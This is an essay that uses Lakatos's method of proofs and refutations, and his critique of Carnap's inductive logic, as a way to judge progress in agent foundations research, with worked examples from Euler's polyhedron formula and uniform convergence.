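# Lakatos's philosophy of mathematics as a standard for progress in agent foundations research

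## What agent foundations research is, and why its progress is hard to judge

Agent foundations is mathematical research on idealised reasoning and decision-making by agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Textbook decision theory treats the agent as separate from its problem, as a player is separate from the board. But a computer program is part of its environment. People can read its code and copy it, other programs around it may reason about it, and it may be able to rewrite itself. Researchers took up these questions because they were worried about very capable AI, but they mostly publish definitions and theorems, and a logician with no interest in AI could follow much of their work.

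Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, gave two accounts of how a body of research improves, one for mathematics and another, from 1970, for empirical science. At first sight, agent foundations fits neither account well, because its methods are mathematical but its subject is supposed to be something in the world.

### A program that must choose its successor

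Suppose a program controls a reservoir's gates and must never let the water rise above a set level. An engineer offers a rewritten version that is faster and forecasts rain better. Should the old program give it control of the gates?

The old program cannot decide whether to approve the new version by listing everything it will do, because the new version is worth having for the moves it will find that the old one would miss. The old program can instead reason about how the new one reasons. For example, it might reason that the new version opens a gate only after proving that the water will stay below the mark, and that whatever the new version proves is true, so the water will stay below the mark. The hard part is justifying the claim that whatever the new version proves is true, though that claim looks harmless. Researchers call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. The wider topic is called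 tiling agents because each agent approves the next, as one tile follows another.

For most of its history, agent foundations research was based mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to technical research in 2013 and supported an Agent Foundations team until June 2024. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) dates its retreat from alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, and its move into communications and governance to 2023. Nate Soares, then one of its leaders, is sometimes quoted as writing in December 2020 that a research push had "largely failed", but he was referring to a push begun in 2017, which MIRI lists separately from Agent Foundations. MIRI went on supporting Agent Foundations on a smaller scale. When the team left, MIRI named Scott Garrabrant among those who would continue as independent researchers. In the discussion under the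 June newsletter (MIRI, 2024), someone at the institute explained that the leadership did not have enough hope in the work to keep supporting it, though the commenter thought it was a net good that the work existed.

The current home of agent foundations research is Resolution, a new nonprofit. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment theory group, launched it in June 2026 under the name Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Its funding is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, and covers a good deal besides agent foundations (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). The agent foundations team consists of Gillen, Garrabrant, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni (Gillen, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*). They are working on concepts, on trust and legitimacy,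 and on better foundations for game theory, and they place themselves in the tradition that produced tiling agents, reflective oracles and logical induction.

LessWrong's *Agent Foundations*, a running list of posts on the forum where much of this research first appears, shows that Vanessa Kosoy, Cole Wyeth and Alex Altair, who work elsewhere, were all active into 2026. The field is small, though. Iliad planned for about 35 people at the third conference in its series, in March 2026 (*Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*), and the 2025 Shallow Review, a survey of technical AI safety, lists ten papers under agent foundations and four under tiling agents on its *Theory* page.

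This institutional history doesn't show much about whether the mathematics progressed. MIRI (2024) said it changed course because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough. Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to see whether AI could speed up the work. Both are reasonable grounds for decisions about money and people, but an outsider could infer almost nothing from them about what the field has learned since 2013.

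### From puzzle to theorem

Work in the field usually starts from a puzzle in ordinary language, such as the one about the reservoir. The researcher then lists desiderata, the properties that a theory or algorithm must have, before finding one that has them. For the reservoir program, the list might require that it accept a successor that reasons by the same rules, and that it do so by its own reasoning rather than a special instruction to approve. The list might also require that the last program in a long chain of handovers be as capable as the first.

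The researcher then defines the terms. "Reasons" might be defined as "searches for proofs in a particular formal theory", and "approves" as "finds a proof that, if the successor takes over, the water stays below the mark". The researcher can now try to prove either that some program has all the listed properties or that no program can. After an impossibility result, the researcher weakens a desideratum or tries another definition. An August 2023 post on the LessWrong list, "Optimisation Measures: Desiderata, Impossibility, Proposals", has nearly the whole procedure in its title.

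The proof might contain a mistake, which a colleague or a proof-checking program could find. The definition of approval might also miss the concern that prompted it, and critics can argue that it does. But no physical measurement can confirm or refute the theorem. If someone builds a reservoir controller and the valley floods, the flood may show that the controller did not meet the theorem's assumptions, or that those assumptions were the wrong ones to make. The same flood could refute an engineer's claim that this particular controller is safe.

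Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, accepts this description and defends the practice. He wants to understand a real phenomenon by almost exclusively mathematical means, and he finds it hard even to think of an experiment that would help. His reason is that the missing ingredient is understanding: researchers already know the laws of computation, and what they lack is the consequences. Powerful agents do not exist yet to experiment on, he adds, and current models do not display the phenomenon he is after. (He wrote that in August 2025, and it is the sort of claim that each new model puts under strain.)

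In a long reply under the same post, a commenter rejects nearly all of it. The commenter points out that humans exist, that AI models are cheap to query, and that both are agents in some respects but not in others. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the commenter argues, there is no reason to trust it about stronger agents. The commenter also warns of a selection effect, because people tend to remember the pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that did not.

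The critic seems right that it is usually experiments that connect a mathematical framework to the world, and Altair's comparison with cosmology doesn't help him much. Cosmologists cannot intervene on the early universe, but they do observe its remains, and those observations can contradict a bad theory. The theorems may still be valuable despite this objection, but their value has to come from something other than experiment, and Altair does not say how anyone would recognise it. The slogan in Resolution's launch post, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", doesn't explain this either. A proof is valuable because it guarantees its theorem, but it doesn't establish that the theorem is about the right thing.

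Practical use cannot fill the gap at present. Gillen himself expects the work to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon.

### Proofs, programs and self-reference

Most results in the field rest on a few tools that logicians developed in the 1930s or earlier.

A formal theory consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, specified precisely enough for a machine to check a proof line by line. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms govern adding one, addition and multiplication, and they include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A sentence is provable if it is the last line of a finite list in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. It is sound if everything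 it proves is true, which is a stronger condition.

Kurt Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as digits. "There is a proof of φ" then becomes a claim about numbers that Peano arithmetic can express, written □φ. Whenever the theory proves φ, it also proves □φ, because checking a given proof only takes calculation. The reservoir program needed the converse principle, "if □φ then φ", which amounts to asserting within the theory that its own proofs are reliable.

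A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time, and a finite table of rules determines each move. Turing machines can compute anything an ordinary program can, so a theorem about Turing machines applies to programs in general, ignoring limits of time and memory.

The diagonal argument applies a program or a sentence to itself. Suppose a program H could correctly report, for any program and any input, whether the program would ever stop. We could then use H to build a program D that takes the code of any program p, loops forever if H reports that p would stop when run on its own code, and stops otherwise. When run on its own code, D stops if and only if it doesn't stop, so H cannot exist. A similar argument rules out a program that could tell, for every candidate successor, whether it will ever open the wrong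 gate. The reservoir program can at best search for a proof that a candidate never will, and it will have to reject some candidates that would have been fine.

For sentences the construction goes like this. Take any property ψ(x) of numbers that arithmetic can express. Let d(n) be the code number of the sentence that results from putting the number n into the formula whose code number is n. The formula ψ(d(x)) has a code number too; call it b. Now put b into that very formula, and call the resulting sentence, ψ(d(b)), G. By the definition of d, the number d(b) is the code number of G itself. So Peano arithmetic proves

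G ↔ ψ(code number of G),

and G is true exactly if its own code number has the property ψ.

Gödel took ψ to be "is the code number of an unprovable sentence". If Peano arithmetic proved the resulting sentence G, it would also prove □G, as above. But G is equivalent to the denial of □G, so the theory would be inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true. Sentences of this kind arise easily when an agent reasons about its own reasoning or about a copy of itself.

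### What counts as progress in an empirical science

In his 1970 account, Lakatos judges research programmes rather than individual theories. A research programme is a series of theories with a common hard core of claims that researchers refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. For example, if a planet strays from its calculated path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and looks for another body pulling on the planet.

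Anyone can save a theory by endlessly adjusting it, so Lakatos needed a test for when adjustments are legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), each new theory in a research programme must have excess empirical content, meaning that it predicts facts its predecessor did not, and some of those new predictions must turn out to be true. A programme that meets both conditions is progressive; otherwise it is degenerating. Lakatos's favourite successes were bold predictions. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to correctly predict when and where a comet would return. Einstein's theory implied that two stars would appear a different distance apart when their light passed near the Sun during an eclipse, which nobody had thought to measure.

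These predictions impress because they were novel, but it is hard to say what counts as novel. The standard hard case is Mercury. The perihelion of its orbit, the point nearest the Sun, shifts in a way that Newton's mechanics cannot explain without another sizable body disturbing the planet, and there seems to be no such body. Astronomers had known about this discrepancy for decades when Einstein's general relativity yielded the right motion.

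In 1970, Lakatos took a novel fact to be one *not yet known*. The anomaly in Mercury's perihelion was already known, so by this standard Einstein's theory gets no credit for explaining it. That is hard to accept, because if astronomers had overlooked the anomaly until 1920, the same equations and the same orbit would have counted as a major success.

Elie Zahar, a follower of Lakatos, proposed a repair in 1973. He defined a fact as novel if it was *not part of the problem* that the theory's author was trying to solve, regardless of when the fact was discovered. His example was Mercury, because Einstein had not used the planet's known behaviour to construct general relativity. Michael Gardner noticed in 1982 that the example does not match the definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains why. Einstein could have wanted a new theory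 of gravitation to explain Mercury's orbit without putting anything about that orbit into his equations. The orbit would then have been part of his problem, so it would not count as novel under Zahar's definition.

John Worrall developed the idea, illustrated by Zahar's example, that a fact counts as novel support for a theory if whoever built the theory *did not use the fact in building it*. This is called use-novelty, and the Mercury case meets the condition. In *Theory Change in Science*, Worrall emphasizes how the fact follows from the theory. Astronomers had known since antiquity that planets sometimes appear to halt and move backwards across the sky. In the Copernican system, this happens simply because the Earth overtakes another planet or another planet overtakes the Earth, and no assumption has to be tailored to produce it. The observation therefore supports Copernicus's theory even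 though it is much older than the theory.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher suggests that a theory's history can be evidence for it, even if that history is not what makes the theory true. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down the same hundred results before any toss and gets the first 99 right. Both have made the same claim, yet most people would bet on the hundredth toss only with the second person, who evidently has some method. Jarrett Leplin argued that a theorist's hopes and intentions have no bearing on whether the theory is any good. Worrall's version avoids the most serious part of that objection, since anyone can inspect a derivation for tailored assumptions without knowing what its author hoped for.

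Colin Howson raised a different objection, using the example of someone who draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and estimates the share of black tickets from the draws. The draws were used to make the estimate, and they surely support it. Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz, in *Introduction*, describe a later position of Worrall's that bears on such cases. He holds that data used to fix a theory's free parameters do not count again as genuine confirmation, but independent data do. On that view, the original draws fix the estimate and further draws would test it. This gives up some of what Howson's example makes plausible, but it keeps the useful part of the distinction, which is that evidence should have been able to count against the theory after the theory was fixed.

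All of these criteria presuppose facts that a theory gets right or wrong. A theorem about idealised reservoir programs has excess content over earlier theorems in some sense, but no observation can test it, and every new theorem meets the requirement of being "not yet known". It is also unclear what use-novelty would mean for a theorem whose author began by writing down the conditions it had to satisfy. This leaves the question of what can replace a confirmed prediction when the output is a theorem. Lakatos had met a version of this problem before he wrote about physics, in a dialogue about a formula for polyhedra, where a conjecture is improved in response to counterexamples, without any experiments.

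## Euler's formula for polyhedra and the method of proofs and refutations

In 1750 Leonhard Euler was trying to classify polyhedra, solids with flat polygonal faces, when he noticed that V − E + F, the number of vertices (corners) minus edges plus faces, kept coming to 2. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2. Euler tried prisms, pyramids and other solids. He admitted that he had no strict proof, but concluded that so many successes left no room for doubt.

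Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, told the later history of this formula as a conversation in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in the footnotes. The students keep finding solids that violate the formula, but the teacher still finds uses for a proof that seems to have failed. Lakatos wanted to show that informal mathematics grows when people improve their guesses by criticising them, rather than by accumulating theorems that nobody can doubt.

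### Cauchy's proof in three steps

Augustin-Louis Cauchy found the teacher's proof in 1811. It treats the cube as hollow, with a surface of thin rubber. Once one face is cut out, the rest can be stretched flat on a table. The edges may bend, but no vertex or edge disappears, so the flat network has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 5 faces, and 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. The proof must still show that this total is 1 for every such network.

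The next step is to draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and splits one face into two, so the total stays the same. The cube's network needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.

The last step is to remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal deletes a face along with either one edge or two edges and a vertex, so the total doesn't change. The last triangle has a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the total for the network was also 1, and the total for the cube was 2.

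Nothing here seems to depend on the solid being a cube. As late as 1890 the French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières thought that Cauchy had put the formula beyond doubt for every polyhedron. Lakatos's teacher claims much less. He uses "proof" for a thought experiment that breaks a conjecture into smaller claims, called lemmas. In this case there are three:

- any polyhedron with one face removed will stretch flat (the flattening lemma);
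- every new diagonal makes a new face (the diagonal lemma);
- the triangles come off in one of the two ways described, until a single triangle is left (the removal lemma).

A sceptic now has three more specific claims to attack, which is the teacher's reason for thinking the proof useful even if it fails.

### Local and global counterexamples

A student called Gamma challenges the removal lemma by taking a triangle out of the middle of the cube's network. This removes one face but no edges or vertices, so V − E + F falls by one. The lemma is therefore false, but the cube still satisfies Euler's formula. Lakatos called this a *local* counterexample, meaning one that refutes a step of the proof.

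The teacher replies that he should have said "boundary triangle". Gamma then removes boundary triangles in an awkward order. Removing the eighth also removes two edges but no vertex, which leaves two separate triangles and a total of 2. The teacher retreats again and claims only that *some* order of removal keeps the total constant. Another student fairly complains that the teacher has replaced an instruction with a promise that a suitable one exists.

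A *global* counterexample refutes the conjecture itself. One example is a cube with a smaller cubical hollow entirely inside it, for which V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2. Simon Lhuilier published this example in 1812–13, soon after Cauchy's proof. He got the idea from a mineral collection that contained opaque crystals enclosed in translucent ones. The nested cubes are also a local counterexample, because removing a face from one cube leaves the other closed, which refutes the flattening lemma.

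Lhuilier also described a solid shaped like a picture frame. If its corners are mitred, a slanting line joins each outer corner to the nearest inner corner on the front and back. The frame then has 16 vertices (8 outer and 8 inner), 32 edges (12 outer, 12 inner and 8 mitre lines) and 16 faces (4 outer sides, 4 sides facing the tunnel, and 4 each on the front and back). Vertices minus edges plus faces is therefore 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The flattening lemma fails here too, because a surface with a tunnel through it won't lie flat after one face is removed.

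Erasing the mitre lines merges the four front faces into one ring-shaped face and does the same on the back, so the total becomes 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The formula holds, although the solid has a hole through it and Cauchy's argument doesn't apply. This frame is therefore a local but not a global counterexample. It also shows that a solid can satisfy the formula for reasons unrelated to the proof.

### Five responses to a counterexample

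Gamma's response is *surrender*. He argues that one counterexample refutes a conjecture as well as ten do, so the class should drop the formula and try something else. Lakatos first read the dialogue in 1959 in the London seminar of Karl Popper, who took much the same view of refuted conjectures in science. But the formula holds for many solids, and someone who abandons it never finds out why those solids differ from the nested cubes.

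Another student, Delta, prefers *monster-barring*, which saves the conjecture by redefining its terms. The class had been calling any solid with polygonal faces a polyhedron. Delta says a polyhedron is a surface, so the nested cubes are two polyhedra. Somebody produces two tetrahedra joined along one edge, which form a single surface and give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta then requires that exactly two faces meet at every edge. When the picture frame appears, he adds that every point in space must lie on a plane that cuts the polyhedron in just one polygon. The frame fails this requirement at points in its tunnel.

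De Jonquières actually proposed that last definition to exclude the frame. Lakatos notes in a footnote that it also excludes some dented solids that have no tunnel. In the classroom, a student called Alpha suggests saving time by defining a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. The conjecture would then be true by definition, so nobody could refute it or learn anything from it.

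Delta's first move is sensible, since the nested cubes can reasonably be counted as two objects. But his method is flawed because he writes each definition considering only the latest counterexample. He never looks at the proof, so his definitions don't explain what the excluded solids have in common.

*Exception-barring* accepts the monsters as polyhedra and restricts the conjecture to a domain that seems safe. Lakatos (1976), in *Proofs and Refutations*, the posthumous book that grew out of the dialogue, distinguished two forms of it. One is piecemeal exclusion, where the mathematician lists the known kinds of counterexample and claims that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities, tunnels or "multiple structure". The list may miss counterexamples that nobody has found yet. Bağçe and Başkent (2009), in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, go through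 the later parts of the dialogue, where the class meets the crested cube, a cube with a smaller cube on its top face. It has none of the excluded features, but its value of V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 instead of 2.

The other form is strategic withdrawal to a domain so small that it could contain no exceptions. For the Euler formula, that domain might be the convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. This works, but it excludes too many polyhedra that satisfy the formula. An L-shaped block, for example, is not convex, but it gives 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

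*Monster-adjustment* keeps both the conjecture and the definition but counts the monster's parts differently. Johannes Kepler's "urchin" is a spiky solid whose 12 faces are five-pointed stars that pass through one another. It has 12 vertices and 30 edges, which gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. The adjuster says the faces are really the 60 triangles visible from outside, not stars. Counted that way, the urchin has 32 vertices and 90 edges, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Critics in the dialogue object that the triangles are the misreading, because they lie in groups of five, each group in one plane around a hidden pentagon.

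The same trick would make the mitred picture frame satisfy the formula. An adjuster could say that the mitre lines are scratches on a flat surface, not edges, which would change the total from 0 to 2. But the frame would still have a tunnel through it, so the flattening lemma would still fail.

The teacher's own method is *lemma-incorporation*. He finds the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and makes it a condition of the theorem. The picture frame breaks the flattening lemma, so the teacher calls a polyhedron "simple" if it can be stretched flat after one face is removed, and claims the formula only for simple polyhedra. The crested cube is simple, but the top face of its larger cube is a ring. A line from the ring's outer boundary to its inner one adds an edge without splitting the face, so the diagonal lemma fails. The teacher adds a second condition, that every face be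 simply connected, which for a flat face means in one piece and without a hole.

This seems clearly better than exception-barring, even where the two exclude the same solids. The conditions now come with an explanation, because each one marks a place where the argument would otherwise break. "Simple" is also an example of what Lakatos called a proof-generated concept, since its definition came from asking what the proof needs. According to *lakatos as dialectical realist* (2009), a post on the n-Category Café blog, the class had found something worth demarcating, namely the polyhedra whose surface is a deformed sphere. (The frame with ring-shaped faces shows that this is only right if the faces have no holes.)

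### Hidden lemmas and lost content

A cylinder has three faces (top, bottom and jacket), two circular edges and no vertices, so V − E + F = 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 instead of 2. If it counts as a polyhedron, it refutes the conjecture, but it is unclear which lemma it refutes. It stretches flat once its top is removed, so it satisfies the stretching lemma. It also satisfies the diagonal lemma, at least on a literal reading, because a diagonal joins two vertices, and a shape with no vertices has no diagonals that could fail to make a new face.

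So the cylinder is a global counterexample but not a local one, which means that the proof relied on an unstated assumption, or hidden lemma. The lemma is that drawing diagonals eventually turns the network into triangles. Once someone states it, the cylinder refutes it, and the teacher can add it to the conditions. But as Bağçe and Başkent observe, the method in practice incorporates only the lemmas for which somebody has already found a counterexample. A proof may rest on any number of further assumptions that look too trivial to write down.

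Each condition also narrows the theorem. After several rounds, the theorem is roughly that the formula holds for polyhedra that are simple, have simply connected faces, and have triangles that can be removed in some order without changing V − E + F. That last condition is uncomfortably close to the conclusion. Taken to the extreme, this narrowing would leave only the tautology that all Eulerian polyhedra are Eulerian, where "Eulerian" just means that V − E + F = 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this threat points to a deeper problem than finding where the formula holds, namely finding a relation between V, E and F for all polyhedra.

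The solids considered so far are enough to suggest that relation.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F | Lemma that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | none, given a suitable order of removal |
| Nested cubes | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | flattening |
| Picture frame, mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | flattening |
| Picture frame, ring-shaped faces | 16 | 24 | 10 | 2 | flattening and diagonal |
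| Crested cube | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | diagonal |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | none of the three as stated |

For a single surface, let t be the number of tunnels. Let r be the number of lines that someone would have to draw across ring-shaped faces to turn them into ordinary ones. Then, in a simplified version of a formula that Lakatos's students reach,

V − E + F = 2 − 2t + r.

The total for a solid with several separate surfaces is the sum of the totals for each surface. The nested cubes give 2 + 2 = 4, and the mitred frame gives 2 − 2 = 0. The frame with ring-shaped faces gives 2 − 2 + 2 = 2, so it agrees with Euler's formula only by coincidence, because two rings cancel one tunnel. The crested cube gives 2 + 1 = 3. The cylinder is the only example not covered.

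Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, describes the method as having two halves. In the first, mathematicians remove counterexamples by making assumptions explicit. In the second, they look for a stronger statement that also covers the excluded objects, for instance by adding a quantity that was zero in all the original cases, as t and r are for the cube. The counterexamples then become examples of a more general theorem, which recovers the content lost in the first half and adds more.

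Stretching a concept can also go too far. Currie asks why a mathematician should not stretch "polyhedron" until it includes continuous functions, and then worry about how many edges they have. He finds no general rule for separating fruitful stretching from the merely vexatious kind. His best answer is that fruitful stretching leads to interesting new conjectures, which he admits is hardly satisfactory. Mathematicians can still use this test after they have stretched a concept, but it gives them little guidance beforehand.

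### Uniform convergence

Lakatos's other main example comes from the theory of functions. A function is continuous if its graph has no jumps. Cauchy had published a proof that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a definite value at every point, their sum is continuous as well. Niels Henrik Abel pointed to the series

sin φ − ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ − …

Each term is a smooth wave. Between −π and π the series adds up to φ/2, which approaches π/2 as φ approaches π. At π every term is 0, so the sum is 0. The sum therefore jumps at π, and Cauchy's theorem appears to be false.

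On Lakatos's account, Abel replied by exception-barring. He proposed stating such theorems only for functions that can be expanded as a power series, a sum of multiples of 1, x, x² and so on. This was safe, but it excluded many functions for which the theorem holds. In 1847 Philipp Seidel searched the proof for the hidden lemma.

In modern notation, the argument goes like this. Let sₙ(x) be the sum of the first n terms and rₙ(x) the remainder, so that the full sum is f(x) = sₙ(x) + rₙ(x). To show that f has no jump at x, compare it with its value at a nearby point x + h:

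|f(x + h) − f(x)| ≤ |sₙ(x + h) − sₙ(x)| + |rₙ(x + h)| + |rₙ(x)|.

First choose n large enough to make both remainders small. Then choose h small enough to make the remaining term small, which is possible because sₙ is a finite sum of continuous functions. But the n needed to make rₙ(x + h) small may depend on h, which is chosen only after n. In Abel's series, the closer φ is to π, the more terms it takes to get near the sum, so no single n works for all nearby points.

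The proof works if the same n works for every x in the interval. This condition, now called uniform convergence, requires that for every ε > 0 there is an N such that |rₙ(x)| < ε for every n ≥ N and *every x in the interval*. The definition is easy to find by asking what the proof needs, though it would be hard to guess by looking at well-behaved and badly behaved series. It is now a standard part of analysis. Lakatos also took from Seidel the lesson that "a proof can be respectable without being flawless", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

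Currie explains, however, that Lakatos later decided Cauchy had made no mistake. In Lakatos's later view, Cauchy was using a conception of the continuum that went back to Leibniz, under which his theorem was true and Abel's series was not a counterexample. If so, Seidel reinterpreted the theorem within a rival theory instead of repairing its proof. The derivation of uniform convergence is just as instructive either way, but the episode would be weaker evidence that mathematicians historically made progress by finding hidden lemmas.

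### Does the method apply to the rest of mathematics?

Mathematicians who read the original articles often doubted that the method of proofs and refutations applied beyond polyhedra, which are almost physical objects and easy to picture, even with a hole in them. Worrall and Zahar, who edited *Proofs and Refutations*, say in their preface that the material added for the book should allay this doubt, citing the work on Cauchy's theorem and a chapter on Henri Poincaré's later proof of the Euler formula by vector algebra. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that the general patterns apply more widely, but accepts that some details are peculiar to polyhedra.

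This reply shows that the method applies to more than objects one can hold, but not that it is typical. The book's final appendix lists further proof-generated concepts, but Currie notes that it gives a historical explanation for only one, bounded variation (roughly, a limit on how much a function moves up and down in total). Lakatos also claimed that the method entered mathematical practice only in the 1840s, and Currie finds no explanation in the book of how Archimedes, Euler and Gauss got their results without it.

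The history is selective too. Lakatos called it "rationally reconstructed", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one invented quotation from Galileo, which Lakatos admits in a footnote he could not trace. In defence, Currie argues that the order of the dialogue serves teaching, and that Lakatos should have relied more on the merits of his rules and less on their agreement with history.

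Some sympathetic readers think concepts usually change in ways other than through proofs and refutations. *lakatos as dialectical realist* mainly objects that changes in which problems and properties count as central can be rational, but need not be driven by proofs and refutations. Mormann (2002), in *Towards an evolutionary account of conceptual change in mathematics*, proposes that concepts change mainly through the deliberate variation of axioms. He also observes that many people cite Lakatos's book respectfully but few have tried to build on it. Mathematicians do justify definitions in ways unrelated to repairing a proof. A handful of episodes chosen by the method's inventor can't support a general law of mathematical growth, but they do support the more modest claim that these responses to counterexamples differ and that some are better than others.

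The other main objection is about rigour. Once a proof is fully formal, no crystal collection will produce an exception. Worrall and Zahar inserted a note into Lakatos's own text to say that there is no serious sense in which such proofs are fallible. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is "Quite so", with two reservations. A formal proof establishes only that the theorem is true *if the axioms are*. And it counts as a proof only relative to a logic, since an argument that is valid in classical logic may fail in a weaker one. (Lakatos's own dialogue may even suit a weaker logic. The class keeps working with a proof and a counterexample that contradict each other, and Baskent (2025), in *Proofs and Refutations", non-classically and game theoretically*, reads it as an example of paraconsistent reasoning, in which a contradiction does not imply everything.)

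Currie accepts the editors' point about validity but thinks it misses Lakatos's aim. Once the theorem is restricted to simple polyhedra, the picture frame shows that the theorem isn't informative enough about the things people wanted to understand, but it doesn't refute anything. A formal proof doesn't rule out that objection, or what Lakatos called heuristic falsifiers, which are informal results that contradict the formal theory meant to capture them.

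The objection matters a great deal for agent foundations, where theorems about Peano arithmetic and Turing machines are far closer to formal proof than the rubber-sheet argument for Euler's formula is. Lakatos expected his method to apply there too. He described metamathematics, the mathematical study of formal theories to which Gödel's theorem belongs, as a growing informal subject in which historians would recognise the same patterns. But elsewhere in the same introduction he implied that a formal theory leaves room only for mechanical checking or lucky guesses. Currie rightly finds this strange, because people can investigate formal systems with the heuristics that Lakatos recommends.

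The most sensible way to carry the method over to agent foundations is therefore as a set of questions about particular results, with no assumption that the field must have followed the pattern:

1. *What was the informal conjecture?* In agent foundations it may be a hope that someone expressed as a desideratum, such as that a program should be able to approve a successor that reasons as it does.
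2. *What refuted it?* A refutation might be a single awkward case or an impossibility theorem, and it might hit the conjecture, a step in an argument for it, or both.
3. *Which response followed?* Researchers may have given up, changed a definition, retreated to a safe domain, reinterpreted the case, or looked for the assumption that failed.
4. *Did a concept come out of the proof?* The test is whether someone found the definition by asking what an argument needed, as Seidel did, or had it beforehand.
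5. *Was content gained or lost?* A restricted theorem may be true and say very little, while a generalised one may explain the very cases that caused the trouble.

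## Judging a whole formal programme: Carnap's inductive logic and mathematics after Lakatos

These questions suit single results, but a research programme can do well on all of them for years and still drift away from the problem that made people care about it. Lakatos considered this possibility in 1968, when he judged the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a German philosopher who worked from the 1940s until his death on a mathematical account of how evidence supports a hypothesis. Like agent foundations, Carnap's programme produced definitions and theorems but no predictions that an experiment could refute.

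### From scientific theories to coloured balls

Deductive logic settles whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Carnap wanted an inductive logic that would also cover weaker support, by giving a number between 0 and 1 for how far evidence e supports a hypothesis h. His method was to choose a measure m, which assigns a weight to every sentence of a simple formal language according to the laws of probability. The degree of support is then

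c(h, e) = m(h and e) / m(e),

the share of e's weight that falls on cases where h is true as well. The definition is easy, and nearly all the work goes into choosing m.

The standard toy case is an urn with balls of k colours. Someone draws n balls, putting each one back, and b of them are black. For a family of measures that Carnap published in 1952, the probability that the next ball is black is

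(b + λ/k) / (n + λ).

The user chooses λ, which Groves (2015), in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, describes as a measure of unwillingness to change one's mind. Suppose there are two colours, and 8 of the first 10 balls are black. With λ = 0, the probability that the next ball is black is 0.8, the observed frequency. With λ = 2 it is 9/12 = 0.75, and with λ = 20 it is 18/30 = 0.6, close to the 0.5 that the formula gives before any draws.

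A scientific theory is usually more than a bet on the next ball, though. Take λ = 2 and two colours, and suppose that the first N balls have all been black. Multiplying the formula's successive answers gives the probability that the next M balls will all be black too:

(N + 1) / (N + M + 1).

After a thousand black balls, the probability that the next thousand are all black is about 0.5, and the probability that the next million are all black is about 0.001. This probability approaches 0 as the number of further balls grows, so a law about infinitely many cases has probability 0 however much evidence supports it. Some other measures avoid this result by giving laws a positive probability at the start. Kuipers (2006), in *A Brand New Type of Inductive Logic*, explains that Carnap was unwilling to do that. Carnap restricted inductive logic to supplying probabilities for use in decisions.

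### Degenerating problem-shifts

Carnap was then in a long dispute with Popper about how evidence bears on theories, and most people thought Carnap had won. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a later summary of the common verdict, in which Popper's supposed refutations had all failed while "Carnap gets an A+" for careful work. Lakatos didn't dispute the quality of the work, and he couldn't point to failed predictions because inductive logic made no predictions. He needed a way to criticise a programme whose individual results were fine.

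Lakatos compared the problems people set out to solve with the problems they end up solving. In *Changes in the Problem of Inductive Logic* (1968), he points out that these often differ. He calls the problem-shift progressive if the new problem is more interesting than the original, and degenerating if the new problems are "less interesting than the original one". In the extreme case, researchers are left with only the problems they themselves created while trying to solve the original.

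Changing the subject is therefore not a fault in itself. The students in Lakatos's dialogue benefited from doing so when they stopped asking where Euler's formula holds and started looking for a more general formula.

The test also doesn't depend on the number of results. Lakatos observed that a successful programme always has dozens of puzzles, some of its own making, and that people busy with them can move far from the original problem without noticing. He recommended that they occasionally stop and check how far they have gone. The test's obvious weakness is that he did not define "interesting", so two people who agree about every theorem can disagree about whether a shift was degenerating.

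Carnap began by asking how facts could partially confirm scientific theories. On Lakatos's account, his attempt to answer this question produced sub-problems, which produced sub-problems of their own, and he solved enough of them for the programme to look healthy. But he finished, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

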